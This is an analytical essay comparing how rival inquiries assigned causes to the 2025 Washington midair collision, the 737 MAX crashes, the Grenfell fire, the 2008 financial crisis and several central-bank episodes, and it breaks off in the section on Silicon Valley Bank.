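The day after the collision, before investigators had determined a cause, President Donald Trump suggested at a White House briefing that diversity hiring at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had played a part. A year later, Homendy (2026), the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the supervisor and the four controllers in the tower had all been certified and qualified, which counts against the President's explanation. The Board did find that controllers had made mistakes, but it linked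 these to their workload. One controller was handling both helicopters and planes, with up to 12 aircraft at a time, although there were enough staff on duty to split the job.

A House subcommittee, the Board and the Army then each conducted an official investigation. They disagreed more about what to call the accident than about what had happened.

| | House subcommittee, December 2025 | Safety Board, January 2026 | Army, released October 2026 |
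|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Missteps by the helicopter | The FAA's placement of a helicopter route near a runway approach, and its failure to act on warnings | Two broken radio transmissions, and a controller who could have prevented the crash |
| Why the helicopter did not pass behind the jet as instructed | The pilot failed to follow instructions | The crew did not hear the instruction, because one of them had pressed the transmit switch | A broken transmission |
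| Why the helicopter was not broadcasting its position | The system was turned off | The system was on, but somebody had set it up wrongly | Improper maintenance |

Much of the subcommittee's emphasis follows from its terms of reference, which were to find failures within the Defense Department. The design of the route and the workload in the tower were not its subject, and the Washington Times (2025) noted that its report was limited to the department's actions. The House Oversight Committee's *The DCA Incident* (2025) lists the pilot's failure to follow the controller's instructions among the missteps, although it acknowledges that the crew may not have heard part of them. It also lists the missing position broadcast, but according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the broadcast would not have given the jet's crew or the controller any better information, partly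 because the jet had no equipment to receive it.

The Safety Board had the widest mandate and looked furthest back in time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) summarises its 74 findings and 50 recommendations, of which 33 were addressed to the FAA and eight to the Army. The Board found that controllers at the airport had proposed moving or removing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, and that the FAA had done neither. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an FAA system automatically produced 874 reports of potentially risky encounters around the airport, and the agency's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

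The Board's statement of probable cause is four sentences long and names several failures, though such statements more often name a single main one. It begins with the FAA's route, the FAA's neglect of warnings and the system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Phrases such as "also causal" then introduce the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower's overload and the Army's failure to teach its pilots about altimeter errors. The Board did not specify how much each factor mattered, but the order suggests a ranking. Claims Journal's *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision That Killed* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the Board as finding FAA failures largely responsible.

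The Army completed its own report in May 2026 and released it in October, after months of pressure from the victims' families. The lieutenant general who wrote it blamed breakdowns at every level but called the two broken transmissions "the most salient contributing factor", according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision and calls for safety* (2026). The Board had described two transmissions that the helicopter crew only partly received. About two minutes before the collision, the crew missed the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was heading for a different runway. Twenty seconds before the collision, they missed the words telling them to pass behind the jet.

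The Army also faulted the controller for not telling the helicopter crew more precisely where the jet was, and for not warning the jet about the helicopter. The Board agreed, concluding that a standard safety alert to either crew could have averted the collision. Both reports found that the route allowed as little as 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing plane. Even that separation depended on the helicopter staying near the riverbank, which the route did not require. Both also mention altimeter error and the limits of night-vision goggles. *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision and calls for safety* (Funk, 2026) describes the Board's investigation as broader than the Army's, with an emphasis on the FAA's years of missed warnings and the military's weak safety culture.

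Blame avoidance could explain part of that difference. "Broken transmission" sounds like an equipment fault, whereas the Board found that a helicopter pilot had blocked the second message by pressing a switch for 0.8 seconds. But the Army also reported many of its own failings, including unresolved altimeter problems, crews who had not flown their minimum hours and a working group that never discussed near misses. The US government had already admitted in court in December 2025 that failures by the Army and the helicopter's pilots had contributed to the deaths, so the Army had little left to deny. A simpler explanation is that an Army officer would naturally focus on what happened to an Army crew and recommend changes the Army could make.

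The Board had an interest too, since one of the contributing factors it listed was the FAA's failure to carry out the Board's own earlier recommendations, including one for equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft. It did have evidence for this factor, because it calculated that such equipment could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. By October 2026, the FAA, which the Board named first in its finding of probable cause, had made less progress on the Board's recommendations than the Army, which it named last. The Board was satisfied with the Army's progress on seven of eight recommendations, while the FAA had failed to carry out roughly a third of those addressed to it.

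### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, an automated flight-control program, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Business Jet Traveler's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* groups them into design flaws, weak oversight by US regulators, poor cockpit teamwork, and maintenance lapses. The Associated Press' *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (2019) quotes an investigator who applied the counterfactual test to the list: "If one of the nine hadn't occurred, maybe the accident wouldn't have happened."

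In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, released in December 2022, concluded that MCAS alone had made the plane unrecoverable. The American board argued that the crew's response, their handling of engine thrust and the airline's training were also critical, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The French accident investigators, the BEA, thought the report had not dealt adequately with the crew's performance.

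The Indonesian and Ethiopian reports differ partly because they cover different flights. The Ethiopian crash alone allows a better comparison, because Ethiopian, American and French investigators could all use the same recorder data. The French agency had extracted that data in Paris, where the Ethiopians had sent the recorders to keep the work independent of Boeing's home country.

Part of the disagreement was about how far back to trace causes within a few minutes of flight. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* explains that the French concentrated on the period after the sensor failed but before MCAS first acted, and believed that the crew's actions during it had played a role in the accident. An account that starts when MCAS first pushed the nose down leaves that period out.

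Ethiopia and the United States had opposing interests, because the Ethiopian government owns the airline whose pilots and training the others criticised, and Boeing is American. The French comments matter most here, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and had no obvious reason to protect Boeing. The French agreed with the Americans, so the Ethiopian report probably did understate the crew's role.

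Examining the crew's performance would not make the crew the dominant cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the accident, but reports that some participants thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role in the sequence. Concentrating on the software makes sense because correcting it protects every later crew, including ones that respond badly. But an inquiry can also examine why the pilots struggled, which may help crews facing some other failure.

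International rules partly address such disputes. A country that takes part in an investigation may comment on the draft, and if the lead investigators reject its comments, it may ask them to append the comments to the final report. The Ethiopians did not include the American comments, so the NTSB published them on its own website, and the French published their own comments too. Readers can compare the accounts, but anyone who reads only the official report will not learn that the other investigators disagreed.

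### Grenfell Tower and the fear that nobody will answer

Critics of the Grenfell Tower inquiry made the opposite complaint, that it had named too many causes. The fire began with an electrical fault in a fridge, much like the short circuit in Mackie's example, but hardly anyone calls the fridge the cause of the 72 deaths. The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, is more than 1,500 pages long and traces the disaster's causes back decades.

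*Grenfell inquiry* (Kenyon, 2024) describes how the inquiry's report held many parties responsible. The government had known about the danger of flammable cladding since a 1991 fire at a Merseyside tower block, and by 2016 officials were well aware of the risks but had not acted. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had recognised their danger by 2007 but kept selling them. It denied selling an unsafe product or misleading regulators. The organisation that managed the tower for the council had come to regard some residents who complained as troublemakers. Throughout the inquiry, the parties said somebody else was at fault.

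Critics such as the political scientist Matthew Flinders feared that with so many bodies responsible, nobody would be held to account. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which dozens of people each contribute a little to a harm and each can truthfully say that others did more.

The main reply is that an inquiry is not meant to punish. The Inquiries Act 2005, which governed this one, forbids an inquiry to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. That is a job for the police and the courts, and the Metropolitan Police were still investigating when the report came out. Blame, like attributable shares, need not add up to a fixed total, so the government's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's blame. People can also be held to account after a report that finds many causes, as the Dutch defence minister's resignation showed.

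It also matters whether an inquiry says who did what. The Grenfell report names companies and public bodies and says what each knew and when, which gives prosecutors and claimants a starting point. The Army's report on the Washington collision was less specific. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, complained that it assigned responsibility broadly across the Army and did not say who had allowed the risks to persist. An inquiry could name a single cause without answering that question.

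The reply depends on the courts acting, and in the Grenfell case they have been slow to do so. To encourage witnesses to speak freely, the attorney general promised in 2020 that prosecutors would not use witnesses' oral evidence to the inquiry against them, so the police have had to build their own case. When the final report appeared, more than seven years after the fire, a decision on criminal charges was still about two years away.

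## Why did the inquiry into the 2008 crisis end in three reports?

The ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress created in May 2009, published three rival explanations of the crisis in January 2011, even though they had the same mandate, staff and documents. The investigators who disagreed about the second 737 MAX crash, by contrast, worked for three different governments.

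The commissioners agreed on the outline of events. From the late 1990s, US house prices rose far above their historical trend, and lenders made more and more mortgages to people who were unlikely to repay them. Financial firms bundled the mortgages into securities, rating agencies wrongly rated many of them safe, and banks in America and Europe bought them with borrowed money, much of it due back the next day. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted, the securities lost value and nobody could tell which banks were solvent. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and nine other large institutions failed, nearly failed or had to restructure. Lenders stopped lending, and a deep recession followed.

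### Six votes to four

Democratic leaders in Congress chose six of the commission's members and Republican leaders chose four. The commission could subpoena witnesses, and in eighteen months it interviewed more than 700 of them and held 19 days of public hearings, according to *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (Lo, 2012). The main report won the votes of all the Democratic appointees and none of the Republicans. Three of the Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, wrote a dissent together. The fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own, so party loyalty cannot fully explain the split.

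The way the members worked did not help them agree. *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (Pollock, 2016) includes Holtz-Eakin's recollection that the chair, Phil Angelides, kept all ten members in a room for full days and urged them towards a consensus while refusing to change his own interpretation. This is only one side's account. Holtz-Eakin also pointed out that the administration had proposed its financial reforms before the commission started work. Congress passed them as the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, six months before the report came out, so the members had little to gain by compromising. Six members could also publish a report without the other four, whereas neither party could outvote the other on the evenly split 9/11 Commission.

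The competing stories were circulating well before the report. In a newspaper article on the day of its release, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas recalled that in November 2009 two Brookings Institution economists had described three common narratives of the crisis. One, which the three dissenters recognised as Wallison's view, blamed government intervention in housing. Another, which they attributed to the majority, blamed greedy bankers and their influence in Washington.

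The split was narrower than the press conferences made it look. PBS NewsHour's *Financial Crisis Commission Does Strike Some Common Ground* (2011) noted that the majority and the three dissenters both faulted mortgage lenders, the firms that turned mortgages into securities, and the rating agencies. They disagreed about which of these failures should be called causes and what had led to them.

### The three arguments

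The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission judged in its *Conclusions* that the crisis had been avoidable. It found widespread failures of financial regulation, dramatic breakdowns in corporate governance, too much borrowing and risk-taking by households and Wall Street, unprepared policy makers, and lapses in ethics at every level. In this account, the collapse of the housing bubble triggered the crisis, and weaknesses that had built up over years let the collapse do so much damage. The majority argued that regulators could have prevented those weaknesses by adopting and enforcing stricter rules.

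In their dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas objected that the majority report treated too much of what went wrong as a cause of the crisis, and that "when everything is important, nothing is." They listed ten causes they considered essential. Savings from China, other developing countries and oil producers made borrowing cheap and created a credit bubble, which fed a housing bubble and a boom in risky mortgages. Failures in credit ratings and securitisation turned those mortgages into toxic assets. Large firms then concentrated their bets on housing, held too little capital and relied on overnight loans. Some firms were so entangled with others that governments were afraid to let them fail, while unconnected firms got into trouble together because they had made the same bad bet. The last two causes on the list are the panic of September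 2008 and the damage it did to the wider economy.

The dissent by Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas used a version of the counterfactual test. Mortgage fraud had done tremendous harm, they wrote, but the bubble and the crisis would probably have happened without it, so they classed it as a contributing factor. They set aside loose monetary policy in much the same way. The test is harder to apply to the rest of their list because, as they admitted, economists still poorly understood what had caused the housing bubble. They also accused the majority of confusing causes with effects, but their own tenth cause, that the financial crisis caused an economic crisis, is an effect.

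In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), Wallison argued for a single explanation. He said everyone already agreed that the immediate cause was the default of an unprecedented number of bad mortgages, and that the commission's real job was to find out why anyone had made them. He counted 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all US mortgages, and traced them to a 1992 law. It required a set share of the mortgages bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, to be loans to people with incomes at or below the local median. That share rose from 30% to 55% by 2007. He argued that government pressure also pushed banks, a federal mortgage insurer and some subprime lenders towards the same borrowers, and that standards fell because too few of these borrowers were creditworthy. The share of home-purchase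 loans with a down payment below 3% rose from 0.5% in 1990 to almost 40% in 2007.

The two dissents disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wallison compared the United States in 2008 with its own past. Low interest rates, foreign money and housing optimism had all occurred before without leading to a mortgage crisis, so he concluded that the bad loans were the abnormal factor. Hennessey and his two colleagues compared the United States with other countries at the same time, which made American housing policy look like a local detail. Mackie's question about what caused a man's skin cancer likewise has different answers depending on whether the man is compared with his earlier self or with other people.

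Risky loans were not the only new thing, which weakens Wallison's comparison with earlier decades. He described the regulatory and financial structure as much the same, but the majority's figures, reported by PBS NewsHour, show that the financial sector's debt rose from $3 trillion in 1978 to $36 trillion in 2007, more than doubling as a share of the economy.

### Bubbles and bank failures abroad

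Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland all had housing bubbles, some more pronounced than the American one, and several of these countries used little American-style securitisation. Large financial firms also failed in Iceland, Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom. The three dissenters used these facts to challenge everyone else's explanations. If the political influence of Wall Street caused the crisis, they asked, why did banks fail in Denmark? If deregulation in Washington caused it, why did banks fail in European countries whose rules were often stricter?

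This is good evidence against any explanation that relies wholly on American institutions, including Wallison's. It is weaker evidence about what caused the American crisis, because housing bubbles can have different causes, and Spain's could have had a different one from America's. Some foreign banks had also bought American mortgage securities, which would have spread an American problem abroad.

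The comparison does not show that regulators were blameless, either. The dissenters themselves blamed international capital standards, which let banks hold less capital against highly rated debt, and that was a regulatory failure in both the United States and Europe. On this evidence, the majority's mistake was to treat failed regulation as an American problem, although the commission's mandate covered both domestic and global causes.

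### How much did the Community Reinvestment Act matter?

The popular version of the housing argument blames the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that directs regulators to encourage banks to lend in all the neighbourhoods where they take deposits, including poorer ones. The Federal Reserve governor Kroszner (2008) addressed this claim in *The Community Reinvestment Act and the Recent Mortgage Crisis*, a speech he gave three months after Lehman failed. He reported that Fed staff had studied loan records from 2005 and 2006 and found that only 6% of higher-priced loans, the category that includes subprime, were made by banks covered by the Act to lower-income borrowers or neighbourhoods in the areas where it applied.

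The staff also compared neighbourhoods just below the Act's income threshold with neighbourhoods just above it. The two groups should differ little except that the Act targeted the first, and subprime borrowers fell behind on their payments at essentially the same rate in both. The Fed economists Bhutta and Ringo (2015) reviewed later work in *Assessing the Community Reinvestment Act's Role in the Financial Crisis* and described one contrary study. It found that banks approved more loans around the time of their inspections under the Act and that more of those loans went bad. The estimated increase in delinquencies was between zero and two percentage points. Critics doubted even that, because inspectors look at loans made well before the inspection.

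A peer-reviewed paper did blame the Act, but a later paper disputed its result. *Role of the Community Reinvestment Act in Mortgage Supply* (Saadi, 2020) found that tougher enforcement in 1998 had increased lending, house prices and later defaults in eligible neighbourhoods. According to *Reexamining the 'Role of the Community Reinvestment Act in Mortgage Supply'* (Brevoort, 2024), the tougher rules had taken effect two and a half years before the date Saadi used, and the effect disappeared when the date was corrected. Brevoort concluded that Saadi had picked up the first collapse of the subprime market, which followed Russia's debt default in August 1998.

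The Fed has a reason to defend the Act because it helps enforce it, and Brevoort's paper also came from the Fed. The three Republican dissenters had no such reason and also concluded that the Act was not a significant cause.

None of this settles Wallison's own argument, which rests mainly on the targets for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bhutta and Ringo note that those targets were separate from the Act and, unlike it, set numerical quotas. Kroszner found that about 60% of the higher-priced loans went to middle- or higher-income borrowers or neighbourhoods. Some of those borrowers earned less than the median and so counted towards the targets, but many probably did not. Wallison could reply that standards fell for everyone once lenders had lowered them for some. That is possible, but it needs evidence beyond the count of 27 million risky loans, which does not show how many the policy produced.

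### How economists rank the causes

In 2017 the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business asked its panels of American and European economists to rate 12 factors from 0 to 5 for their importance to the crisis. Flawed regulation and supervision came first, averaging 4.37, according to the school's *What Contributed Most to the Financial Crisis?* Underestimating the risk of engineered securities came second, at 4.04, followed by fraud and bad incentives in mortgages, inflated beliefs about house prices, and rating agency failures. Government subsidies for mortgages and home ownership came ninth, global savings imbalances tenth and loose monetary policy eleventh.

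The ranking seems at first to support the majority's account. Wallison's cause is near the bottom, and so is the flow of foreign savings, which the other dissenters had called the most important macroeconomic explanation. The European panel also put regulation first, which weakens the objection that blaming regulators is an American habit.

The wording of the poll gave regulation an advantage, though. The Initiative on Global Markets' *Factors Contributing to the 2008 Global Financial Crisis* (2017) shows that the item covered inadequate rules, inadequate supervision or both, for banks, shadow banks, financial infrastructure and the connections between them. Almost any financial failure could have been prevented by some rule or supervisor, so an item that broad will pass the counterfactual test in nearly every crisis. The panellist Marco Pagano complained that several items were facets of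 one phenomenon, citing flawed regulation and bankers' belief that they were too big to fail as an example. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, for the same reason that attributable shares need not, and many panellists gave a 5 to several factors.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, the Nobel laureate Bengt Holmström gave mortgage fraud and incentives a 1, while two other laureates, Angus Deaton and Richard Thaler, gave them a 5. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford gave inflated house-price beliefs a 5, mortgage fraud and incentives a 3, and everything else a 0 or a 1. The ranking is better read as a measure of expert opinion in 2017 than of what happened.

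### Twenty-one books and no agreed facts

Lo reviewed 21 books on the crisis, 11 by academics and 10 by journalists and former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson, and found no single narrative. The writers disagreed about when the crisis started. It could have begun when house prices peaked in 2006, when short-term credit dried up in 2007 or when Lehman failed in 2008. Lo was more troubled that they disagreed on basic facts, such as whether bank executives took too much risk or whether the system had too much borrowing.

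Lo gives an example of how a false cause can take hold. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote that a 2004 change to the agency's rules had freed investment banks from a limit on debt of about 12 times their capital. The New York Times took up the story that October and reported that Bear Stearns had reached 33 to 1. This seemed to identify a clear cause with an easy remedy, bringing back the old rule. But the 2004 change had not loosened any such limit, and the one Pickard had in mind had not applied to the large firms. Government auditors found that three of the four big investment banks they examined had carried more debt relative to capital in 1998 than in 2006, which anyone could have checked in the companies' published accounts.

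Lo contrasted this confusion with the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports, and argued that finance needed an equivalent of the flight recorder so that everybody would start from the same facts. Better data would have disproved the story about the 2004 rule much sooner. But it would not have brought the commission to agree on one cause, just as shared recorder data did not end the dispute over the 737 MAX. Facts can rule out bad explanations but may leave several good ones, and the commission's members disagreed mostly about those.

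### The Pecora hearings

An earlier investigation had much more influence on the law. After the stock market crash of 1929 and the bank failures that followed, a Senate committee investigated Wall Street from March 1932 to June 1934, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. Its best-known chief counsel, Ferdinand Pecora, questioned the country's most powerful bankers, including J. P. Morgan Jr. and Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank.

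The law professor Wilmarth's *Prelude to Glass-Steagall* describes the abuses that came to light at National City and Chase, then the two largest commercial banks. Each had set up a securities business alongside its ordinary banking. They sold risky foreign bonds to the public, including their own depositors, with misleading prospectuses and high-pressure sales methods. They also organised trading pools to push up the price of their own shares, and insiders made fortunes. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2021) quotes a historian who wrote that the hearings, by producing villains, "translated complicated economic problems into moral terms."

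In June 1933, a year before the committee published its final report, Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial banking from issuing and selling securities. Dodd-Frank also came before the report on the 2008 crisis, so both times Congress acted on the explanation current at the time and not on a finished inquiry.

Sixty years later, *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) tested part of the story. (Randall Kroszner later gave the Fed's speech on mortgages.) If commercial banks had been using their position to fool the public, the securities they sold before the Act should have done worse than those sold by specialist investment banks. The paper found no evidence that they did. Investors seem to have allowed for the conflict of interest, which pushed the commercial banks towards selling better securities.

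Both findings can be true, because the hearings showed that two banks behaved badly, while Kroszner and Rajan's 1994 paper asked whether commercial banks in general did worse than their competitors. A paper in the *Historical Background* of the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, says that most of what is known about the abuses comes from the Senate hearings, a large part of which dealt with those two banks. They mattered because they were the biggest, but they were not a random sample. The 1994 paper also did not test the other arguments for separation. Wilmarth stresses that both banks needed government bailouts in December 1933, and securities losses can bring down a deposit-taking bank even if nobody is deceived.

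### Laws that outlast their reasons

Congress repealed Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999, five years after Kroszner and Rajan's paper. The 2008 crisis revived the old story that combining the two was to blame, although the three Republican dissenters had denied that the repeal was a significant cause. The Cato Institute noted that in 2016 the Republican platform called for restoring the Act and the Democratic platform called for an updated version. A doubtful finding about cause can survive because the law based on it offers a simple remedy that politicians can propose again after the next crisis.

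Blaming the wrong cause can also leave the real one in place. *The political lessons of Depression-era banking reform* (Calomiris, 2010) argues that a main weakness of American banking in the 1930s was the legal barrier that kept most banks to a single office, so that a bad harvest could ruin them. The 9,096 banks that failed between 1930 and 1933 were mostly small: they made up 37% of all banks but held deposits equal to only about 14% of the average total. Canada's banks had branches nationwide and had avoided such panics. American states had begun to relax their limits on branches, but the reforms of the 1930s, especially deposit insurance, kept small single-office banks alive, and the relaxation stalled for roughly 50 years. Calomiris holds a view of 2008 close to Wallison's and wrote partly to warn against Dodd-Frank, but the evidence that the failed banks were mostly small does not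 depend on his politics.

Holtz-Eakin makes a similar complaint about the response to 2008. He argues that Dodd-Frank regulated derivatives in general, although the only kind involved in the crisis was the credit default swaps sold by the insurer AIG. He says the law also limited banks' trading for their own profit, although that trading had not contributed to the crisis. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, meanwhile, went largely unreformed. He concedes that his side lost the argument over the story of the crisis partly because ten causes are not "a clean message." But he approves of the rules that make large banks hold more capital, because capital absorbs losses whatever caused them. Wallison and the majority could both have supported those rules without agreeing on the cause of the crisis.

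## How do central banks explain crises they had a hand in?

Much of the evidence that the Community Reinvestment Act did not cause the 2008 crisis came from the Federal Reserve, which helps enforce the Act. Central banks often have this kind of conflict of interest. They set interest rates, many of them supervise banks, and they employ many of the economists who study money and banking. After a crisis, the same institution may investigate what happened, provide the expert analysis, and be one of the possible causes. It has a motive to blame others, but it may also know the most about the crisis, and its explanation may be right.

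### The Great Depression

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the Fed turned a recession into the Great Depression by letting the money supply fall by about a third between 1929 and 1933. Banks keep only part of their deposits in reserve and lend out the rest, so each dollar of reserves supports several dollars of deposits. When banks began to fail in large numbers in late 1930, frightened depositors withdrew cash, and the surviving banks built up their reserves in case they were next. Deposits therefore shrank by much more than the cash withdrawn. Prices and incomes fell, more borrowers defaulted and more banks failed. The Fed could have interrupted this by buying government bonds, which would have given banks new reserves, but it did so on a large scale only for a few months in 1932.

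Fed officials at the time saw low interest rates and banks with spare reserves, and concluded that money was already easy. Friedman later pointed out that the Fed's annual report for 1933 had praised how well the system met the public's demand for currency.

Friedman and Schwartz could challenge this account because they did not depend on the Fed for their evidence. They built their own record of the money supply back to 1867, and they used the diary of a Fed board member and the papers of the head of the New York Fed, which showed what officials had argued about in private.

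In November 2002 Ben Bernanke, who had recently joined the Fed's board, spoke at a conference in Chicago for Friedman's ninetieth birthday. He said, "You're right, we did it. We're very sorry." The apology came 39 years after the book, as RealClearBooks' *Milton Friedman, the Prizefighter* (2024) notes, and some seventy years after the Depression. It did the Fed very little harm, since the officials responsible were long gone and Bernanke was an academic who had studied the Depression for most of his career. He said he was slightly abusing his status as a representative of the Fed, so the apology was not a formal finding.

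An institution can oversimplify even when it accepts the blame, and "We did it" is also a stronger claim than Friedman and Schwartz made in their book. They had argued that the Fed exacerbated the Depression, according to RealClearPolicy's *Ben Bernanke vs. Milton Friedman* (2013). Bernanke's own research had added another cause, the loss of failed banks' knowledge about which borrowers were sound. Other economists stress the gold standard, because countries that left it early tended to recover early. Dollars & Sense's *Bernanke's Bad Teachers* complains that Friedman and Schwartz persuaded most orthodox economists to see the collapse as an accident that free markets and a competent Fed would have avoided.

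### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

US inflation rose to its highest level in four decades in 2022, and it had many possible causes. The government had passed three large relief packages, worth $2.2 trillion, $0.9 trillion and $1.9 trillion according to *What caused the U.S. pandemic-era inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023). *What caused the high inflation during the COVID-19 period?* (Leith, 2023) mentions both this spending and the Fed's near-zero interest rates, which had lasted almost two years. Factories and ports could not keep up with orders. Oil rose from less than $70 a barrel in late summer 2021 to more than $100 for most of March to July 2022.

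The best-known critics of the spending warned early. In February 2021 the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers argued that the third package was much larger than the economic shortfall it was meant to fill, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed. They expected the extra spending to make workers scarce, pushing up wages and then prices. According to Brookings' *What caused the U.S. pandemic-era inflation?*, many forecasters, including the Fed's, also expected any pressure to appear mainly in the labour market.

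Blanchard then worked with Bernanke, who had left the Fed in 2014, on a model to test this. It has four linked equations, for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run expectations of inflation. The equations describe how wages and prices respond when jobs are plentiful relative to unemployed workers, when food or energy prices jump, and when goods run short. The economists do a counterfactual test inside the model, running it once with a factor's actual history and once with that factor held at a normal level. The difference between the two runs is the factor's contribution.

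Bernanke and Blanchard found that most of the inflation surge came from shocks that raised prices at a given level of wages, such as jumps in commodity prices and shortages of particular goods. Tight labour markets contributed less, but their effect lasted longer.

Adam Shapiro, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, uses a simpler method that does not require a model of the whole economy. For each of more than 100 categories of consumer spending, *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* compares the month's price and quantity with what past patterns predicted. If both are higher than predicted, or both lower, Shapiro labels the category demand-driven for that month. If one is higher and the other lower, it is supply-driven. In textbook economics, stronger demand raises both prices and sales, while a shortage raises prices and cuts sales. Shapiro then adds up the inflation in each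 group, weighted by spending, to get the shares. In June 2022 Shapiro attributed about half of the recent elevated inflation to supply and about a third to demand. The rest came from categories that were too close to call.

| | Bernanke and Blanchard | Shapiro |
|---|---|---|
| What the method separates | Tight labour markets from shocks to energy, food and scarce goods | Supply-driven from demand-driven categories |
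| How a factor gets its share | Run the model with and without it | Give each category's inflation for the month to one side |
| Where a rush to buy scarce goods appears | Mostly among the price shocks | Under demand if sales beat the prediction, under supply if they fell short |
| Main result | Mostly price shocks, with a smaller but longer-lasting labour market effect | About half supply and a third demand |

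The two results sound alike, but the methods behind them measure different things. Suppose relief cheques lead people to order more cars just as a shortage of computer chips cuts production, and car prices jump. Bernanke and Blanchard's model would attribute most of the increase to the shortage. Shapiro's method is based on sales, so if dealers sold fewer cars than predicted, it would attribute the whole increase to supply, even if prices would have risen only half as much without the cheques. As in the flood example, part of the increase happens only because both causes are present. Bernanke and Blanchard attribute that part to the shortage, while Shapiro attributes it to whichever side moved sales more.

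Someone who blames government spending can therefore accept all of Bernanke and Blanchard's numbers. The two economists say that commodity prices partly reflected strong demand, and that shortages arose when demand shifted and supply was limited. In their account, each camp was partly right, because the pessimists predicted inflation but mostly expected it to come through the labour market.

Other economists at the San Francisco Fed measured the effect of the spending more directly by comparing the United States with other rich countries. They estimated in 2022 that government support might have added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. The figure is rough because the United States differed from the other countries in other ways too. Inflation later passed 10% in the euro area, where governments had spent less on cheques but energy prices rose much more, so American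 spending cannot fully explain the worldwide surge.

Both methods also fail to isolate the Fed's contribution. Bernanke and Blanchard's model has no interest rate in it, and Shapiro's demand category combines relief cheques with cheap credit. This matters because the Fed can restrain demand but can do little about supply, a point Shapiro (2023) quotes in *Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation*. A finding that supply was mostly responsible therefore makes a slow central bank look less negligent. Still, neither study appears to have been slanted towards that finding. Anyone can repeat Shapiro's method with public data, and Bernanke and Blanchard concluded that controlling inflation would require a better balance between labour demand and supply, which left the Fed with work to do.

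### The gilt crisis of 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British government under Liz Truss announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing an independent forecast of their effect. The price of gilts (British government bonds) fell sharply. Many pension schemes held gilts through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to buy more of them. As prices fell, lenders asked these funds for more collateral, and the funds raised it by selling gilts, which lowered prices further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying long-dated gilts to stop the spiral, and it spent £19.3 billion in just over two weeks.

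Bank of England staff, who can see records of individual gilt trades, later estimated that forced selling by these funds caused at least half of the fall in prices. Truss and her supporters have used such figures to argue that the Bank and the pension regulators were mainly responsible for the crisis, and that her tax cuts were much less to blame.

The estimate does not support that conclusion, because the shares attributed to different causes can overlap. Suppose the price of a gilt fell by 20, and would have fallen by only 10 if no fund had been forced to sell. Forced selling then has an attributable share of 50%. But the funds sold because the price had already started to fall. If the tax cuts caused that first fall, there would have been no forced selling without them, and their attributable share is 100%. The budget's real share was probably lower, because interest rates were rising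 around the world and the Bank had announced its own plan to sell gilts the day before the budget. Truss's opponents make the opposite mistake when they say she "crashed the economy" and leave out the funds' borrowing, which made the gilt market so fragile.

The Bank's staff published evidence against the explanation that would have been most convenient for the Bank, that the government caused the whole crisis. Their estimate could still be read as shifting blame to pension funds, which the Bank did not directly supervise. But the Bank is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, and its officials had flagged the risk from this borrowing in 2018.

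### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly during the pandemic, when technology companies deposited large sums, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when the Fed raised interest rates. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected over $100 billion more in withdrawals, so regulators closed it on 10 March.

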